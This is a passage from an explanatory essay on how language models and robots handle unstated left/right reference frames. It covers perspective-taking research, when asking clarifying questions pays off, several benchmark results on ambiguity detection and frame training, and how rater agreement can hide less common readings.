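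Even in the last row, the most common choice accounts for only half of the answers. Listeners also disagree. Duran, Dale and Kreuz (2011) found in *Listeners invest in an assumed other's perspective despite cognitive cost* that many listeners interpreted ambiguous requests from their partner's viewpoint, while others kept to their own. The eye-tracking experiments in *Taking Perspective in Conversation* showed that listeners looked at objects as possible targets even when the speaker couldn't see them, and had to correct for this using knowledge they shared with the speaker.

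*Perspective Taking Reflects Beliefs About Partner Sophistication* (2023) cites earlier findings that speakers use a partner's perspective more when the partner seems to have poor spatial ability or can't give feedback. If people treat robots the same way, they might mean the robot's left less often when they say "left" as robots become more capable. A default based on how people talk to robots today could then become outdated.

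#### A rule that both sides know

Sign languages show how well a fixed convention can work. Signers usually face each other, so a sign made on the signer's left is on the other person's right. Pyers and colleagues cite an earlier study in which signers of eight sign languages nearly always described left and right from their own view, and the people watching overwhelmingly picked the correct picture.

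One experiment compared users of American Sign Language with hearing people who didn't sign and used only gestures. Both groups showed positions from their own viewpoint, but only the signers reliably interpreted positions from the viewpoint of the person showing them. A fixed rule works when both sides know it. A robot's developer can set a default viewpoint, but users need to know what it is.

### Comparing four policies

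When no cue settles whose perspective the user means, a model can use a default frame without saying so, use the default and state it, ask the user, or answer for each frame.

A robot that silently follows a default acts fastest, but the user learns which frame it chose only from the result. If the robot says "I'm moving it toward the window," the user has a chance to stop a mistake. Asking "Toward the window or toward the door?" prevents most mistakes but interrupts the user every time.

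Answering for each frame suits questions better than actions. A model can write "the cup is on her right, which is your left", but a robot can't move the cup both ways. The answer also has to be right in every frame. *Frame Evidence* (2026) tested this with groups of questions that kept the pictures the same and changed the frame. The strongest setup answered half of all the questions correctly, but got all three frames right in only 3 of 48 groups.

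#### When is a question worth asking?

Suppose we measure every cost in seconds of the user's time. Asking costs 5 seconds and always gets a clear answer. The default is right for 80% of users, and a mistake costs C seconds. A robot that follows its default silently then loses an average of 0.2C seconds, so asking is better when 0.2C is more than 5, which means when C is more than 25. In general, asking beats silence when

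C > a / (1 − p),

where a is the cost of asking and p is the probability that the default is right.

Announcing the default changes the comparison. Suppose the announcement takes 1 second. If the robot is about to make a mistake, the user stops it in time in nine cases out of ten, which takes 3 seconds. The average cost is then

1 + 0.2 × (0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × C) = 1.54 + 0.02C.

| Cost of a mistake | Silent default | Announced default | Question |
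|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds (sliding an empty cup back) | 1.0 | 1.6 | 5 |
| 60 seconds (wiping up a spill) | 12.0 | 2.7 | 5 |
| 1,000 seconds (drying out a keyboard) | 200.0 | 21.5 | 5 |

With these numbers, silence is best for mistakes that waste less than about 9 seconds, an announcement is best from there to about 173 seconds, and a question is best above that. The numbers are invented, but they show why one policy won't suit every request. If the user has left the room, an announcement doesn't help.

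A clarifying question can also bring the ambiguity back. The robot in *Interactive Visual Grounding of Referring Expressions for Human-Robot Interaction* (2018) asked questions such as "do you mean this red cup?", and users could correct it with "no, the cup on the left". A few participants said they would not have used phrases like "top left" if the robot hadn't used them first. A robot that asks about the window and the door will probably get an answer in those terms, which mean the same thing from both sides of the desk.

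#### Why an overconfident model asks too seldom

If the model gives its default a probability of 99% instead of the correct 80%, it calculates the threshold for asking as 5 / 0.01 = 500 seconds, not 25. If it chooses only between asking and acting silently, it will act silently when a mistake would waste between 25 and 500 seconds, even though asking would be better. For a mistake that wastes 300 seconds, it calculates that acting silently will lose 3 seconds on average, but the real average is 60. Rewarding a model for correct answers during post-training can make it overconfident in this way.

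Ding, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection*, object more generally to using a model's confidence to decide when to ask, because a model can be confident about an ambiguous instruction and unsure about a clear one. They propose judging ambiguity from the instruction and the scene instead. Their benchmark contains 22,081 instructions for 703 indoor scenes. Of the 11,601 ambiguous instructions, 1,750 depend on viewpoint, with phrases such as "to the left of". They report that the leading language models built for 3D scenes struggled to recognize ambiguity reliably.

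When an instruction uses left or right, a robot could check for ambiguity by working out where the cup would go in each frame. If the destinations match, it can act, and if they differ, it can consider how serious a mistake would be. The model doesn't have to be uncertain about its default frame for this check to work, but it does have to work out positions accurately in both frames, which many models still can't do.

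### Do current models ask?

Small open models almost never ask for clarification unless told to, at least about which object a question means. *AmbiSteer* (Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026) tested three VLMs with about 8 billion parameters each on questions such as "What is the man holding?" for pictures with several men. In one dataset the right response was to answer for each man. In the other it was to ask which man, and the models' usual rate of asking was close to zero.

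The researchers tried a written instruction to ask for clarification when the question was unclear. They also tried steering, which adds a fixed set of numbers to a model's internal activations while it writes. They calculated these numbers from the average difference between responses that recognized the ambiguity and responses that committed to one reading. With Qwen3-VL, steering alone produced a clarifying question in 3% of ambiguous cases, the instruction alone in 44%, and both together in 92%.

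The combination also made models respond this way to clear questions. AmbiSteer therefore uses a classifier to predict whether the input is ambiguous, then steers toward asking or away from it. Averaged over the three models and both datasets, the results were:

| Method | Asked or answered for each, ambiguous questions | Did so on clear questions | Handled appropriately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction and steering | 86.4% | 66.3% | 59.0% |
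| AmbiSteer | 73.6% | 17.0% | 77.0% |

The instruction alone averaged about 62%, so 15 percentage points is a fairer estimate of the gain than 18. In a hand check of 50 ambiguous questions per model, 9 to 16 of each model's responses covered several people as intended but still contained a factual error.

These results may not carry over to ambiguous reference frames. A classifier trained on pictures with several men may not flag a picture with one woman and one cup, because it has no second candidate. *CLUE* (2026) notes that robots typically decide to ask when they find several plausible objects or when the model's output is uncertain. A robot that interprets "the left cup" only in its own frame will find just one match, so it could choose the wrong cup with high confidence and never ask.

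Some evidence suggests that people appreciate being asked. In *CLARA*, Bekris, Glytsos and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot that asks where things should go before it makes a picture of the tidied scene. Six participants gave requests such as "tidy the desk up" and rated from 1 to 5 how well the final picture matched what they had wanted. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 1.40 without questions, and CLARA averaged 2.90. Gemini averaged 2.97 when it made the picture from CLARA's clarified instructions, which suggests that most of the gain came from the conversation.

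Participants were also more satisfied with the interaction when the system asked questions. But the study had only six participants and dates from early 2025, and a request to tidy a desk leaves much more unclear than whose left someone means. More capable assistants may also ask questions more readily than the models in these two studies.

### Training a model to describe both frames

Chen and colleagues, who developed AlloEgo-VLM, asked five models questions such as "Where is the plant?" without specifying a frame, and the models failed to name one in 95–100% of their answers. The published percentages are consistent with a test of 405 questions in which GPT-4o named a frame three times and was right twice. So few answers named a frame that the test cannot show how accurate the models are when they do name one.

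The researchers built examples to train a model to name both frames. GPT-4o first drafted a description of two objects in a photograph. An object detector corrected the objects' positions in the description, a depth map showed which object was farther away, and people fixed the remaining errors, mostly about which way an object faced.

They fine-tuned a small add-on for each of three open models with 500 such examples. They then used the add-on to help write new examples, which people checked before the next round of training. After five rounds they had about 4,000 examples. A separate classifier sends questions about directions to the add-on and other questions to the original model.

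On 1,000 test questions, GPT-4o graded how closely answers matched the reference answers, on a scale of 1 to 10:

| Model | Viewer's frame | Object's frame |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, told only the answer format | 4.51 | 2.65 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, with a detailed explanation of frames | 5.39 | 4.16 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, with AlloEgo training | 8.19 | 6.25 |
| GPT-4o, with a detailed explanation of frames | 7.34 | 5.91 |

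The trained model did best, but some of its advantage may come from having also learned to write answers in the style of the reference answers.

A simulated robot provided a more practical test. It had to find, for example, the plant to the right of a sofa when there was more than one plant. The table shows its successes in ten attempts when the request didn't name a frame:

| Reference object | Format only | Detailed explanation | AlloEgo training |
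|---|---|---|---|
| Table with no front | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Sofa facing the robot | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Chair facing the robot | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Chair facing left | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| Person facing the robot | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Wheelchair facing away | 10 | 10 | 5 |

The average success rate rose from 57% with the format alone to 78%. But for objects with a front, the scoring mostly accepted only the object's own left and right, although the request didn't say whose perspective to use. A user who meant the right side of the sofa as the robot saw it would have preferred the untrained model. The gain therefore shows that training can change a model's default, but it doesn't show that the model worked out what an ambiguous request meant.

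After training, the model could still use the viewer's frame. When requests added "from your perspective", it succeeded in 82% of attempts, the same rate as the original model with the detailed explanation. The wheelchair's left and the robot's left were the same, so the wheelchair result suggests a lack of skill.

Since the model describes both frames, its robot could ask which one the user means whenever the two lead to different plants. In the simulation, the robot instead chose the plant whose description best matched the request.

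### "My", "that", "here" and "today"

Other deictic words, such as "my", raise the same choice between acting, announcing and asking. *Bring My Cup! Personalizing Vision-Language-Action Models with Visual Attentive Prompting* (2025) treats "my cup" as a recognition problem. The system highlights the user's cup in the robot's camera image and rewrites the instruction to match. If two people are in the room, a robot also needs to know who is speaking.

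The word "my" is a good cue that "left" and "right" are from the speaker's perspective. *Perspective-corrected Spatial Referring Expression Generation for Human-Robot Interaction* (2021) recorded 21 descriptions that used the speaker as a landmark, such as "the block on my left", and all 21 used the speaker's frame.

The meaning of "that" often depends on a gesture. The robot in *Take That for Me* (2025) combines the directions of the user's pointing and voice, and can ask questions. Languages also divide up the space around people differently. *Spatial Language, Spatial Memory and Spatial Perspective Taking in Japanese and English* reports that Japanese speakers choose between words like "this" and "that" partly by whether something is near the listener, and that this effect is weaker in English. A Japanese request might indicate that an object is near the robot, and an English translation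 could lose that information.

#### Writing for someone else

When a model writes for someone else, the meanings of "I", "here" and "today" can change together. Suppose that on Monday a manager in London asks a model to draft a message for Ana to send from Leeds on Thursday, and adds, "Say I'm here today and you can bring me your forms." If the manager is dictating Ana's words, "I" is Ana, "here" is Leeds and "today" is Thursday. If the manager is speaking personally, the same words mean the manager, London and Monday. The model could ask which is meant, since a short question is far less trouble than a wrong message to a whole office, or it could write a draft with the names, place and date spelled out so that the manager can spot a mistake.

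People usually adapt to their reader in such cases, as the secret agents did when they wrote to their partners. The evidence is mixed when the reader is absent. Pyers and colleagues report that Schober's speakers used the listener's view even more when they recorded a message for someone who wasn't there, but *Perspective Taking Reflects Beliefs About Partner Sophistication* describes the opposite effect. Few experiments seem to test models on this kind of drafting.

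Models also receive text that someone other than the user wrote without specifying a frame. In one *FoREST* item, a cat is to the right of a dog that faces the camera, and the question is where the cat is from the camera's perspective. Both "left" and "right" are acceptable because the description doesn't say whose right it means, and the dog's right is the camera's left. A user who specifies a viewpoint can therefore still get the wrong answer if the source text doesn't specify one.

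### Raters who share the model's default

Unstated frames are a small example of a broader problem in alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. A robot that smoothly moves the cup to the wrong side has understood the words and carried out the task well, but under a reading the user didn't mean. This can happen without a hidden goal or deception. The user will normally notice the mistake at once and can correct it.

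The mistake is harder to catch when someone other than the user judges the result. Many assistants learn from people who rate their answers, and a rater looking at a photograph sees it from the camera's side. If the rater also reads "left" as the camera's left, the model's answer will look correct. Tversky and Hard provide some evidence that people overlook the choice of perspective. When their photograph showed a man, only 13% of students in the first experiment and 21% in the second made clear whose perspective they were using. Most seem to have assumed that readers would share theirs.

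Combining several raters can hide the less common reading further. Suppose each rater independently reads "left" as the viewer's left 80% of the time and as the woman's left 20%. Among three raters, a majority will favour the viewer's left in about 90% of cases. All three will choose the viewer's left 51.2% of the time and the woman's left only 0.8% of the time, so if the developer keeps only unanimous judgments, about 98% of those will favour the viewer's left. A model's training data would then contain almost no sign that raters chose the woman's left 20% of the time.

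The 80% in this calculation is an assumption, not a measurement of real raters. But strict agreement rules do exist. Ding and colleagues kept an instruction only if all three annotators agreed on whether it was ambiguous, so they dropped it if one annotator overlooked the second reading. Visual Spatial Reasoning similarly dropped disputed captions.

The simplest remedy is to have the person who made the request judge the result, as the participants in the CLARA study did. When that isn't possible, developers could show raters where the user was standing and ask them to mark where the cup should go before seeing what the robot did.
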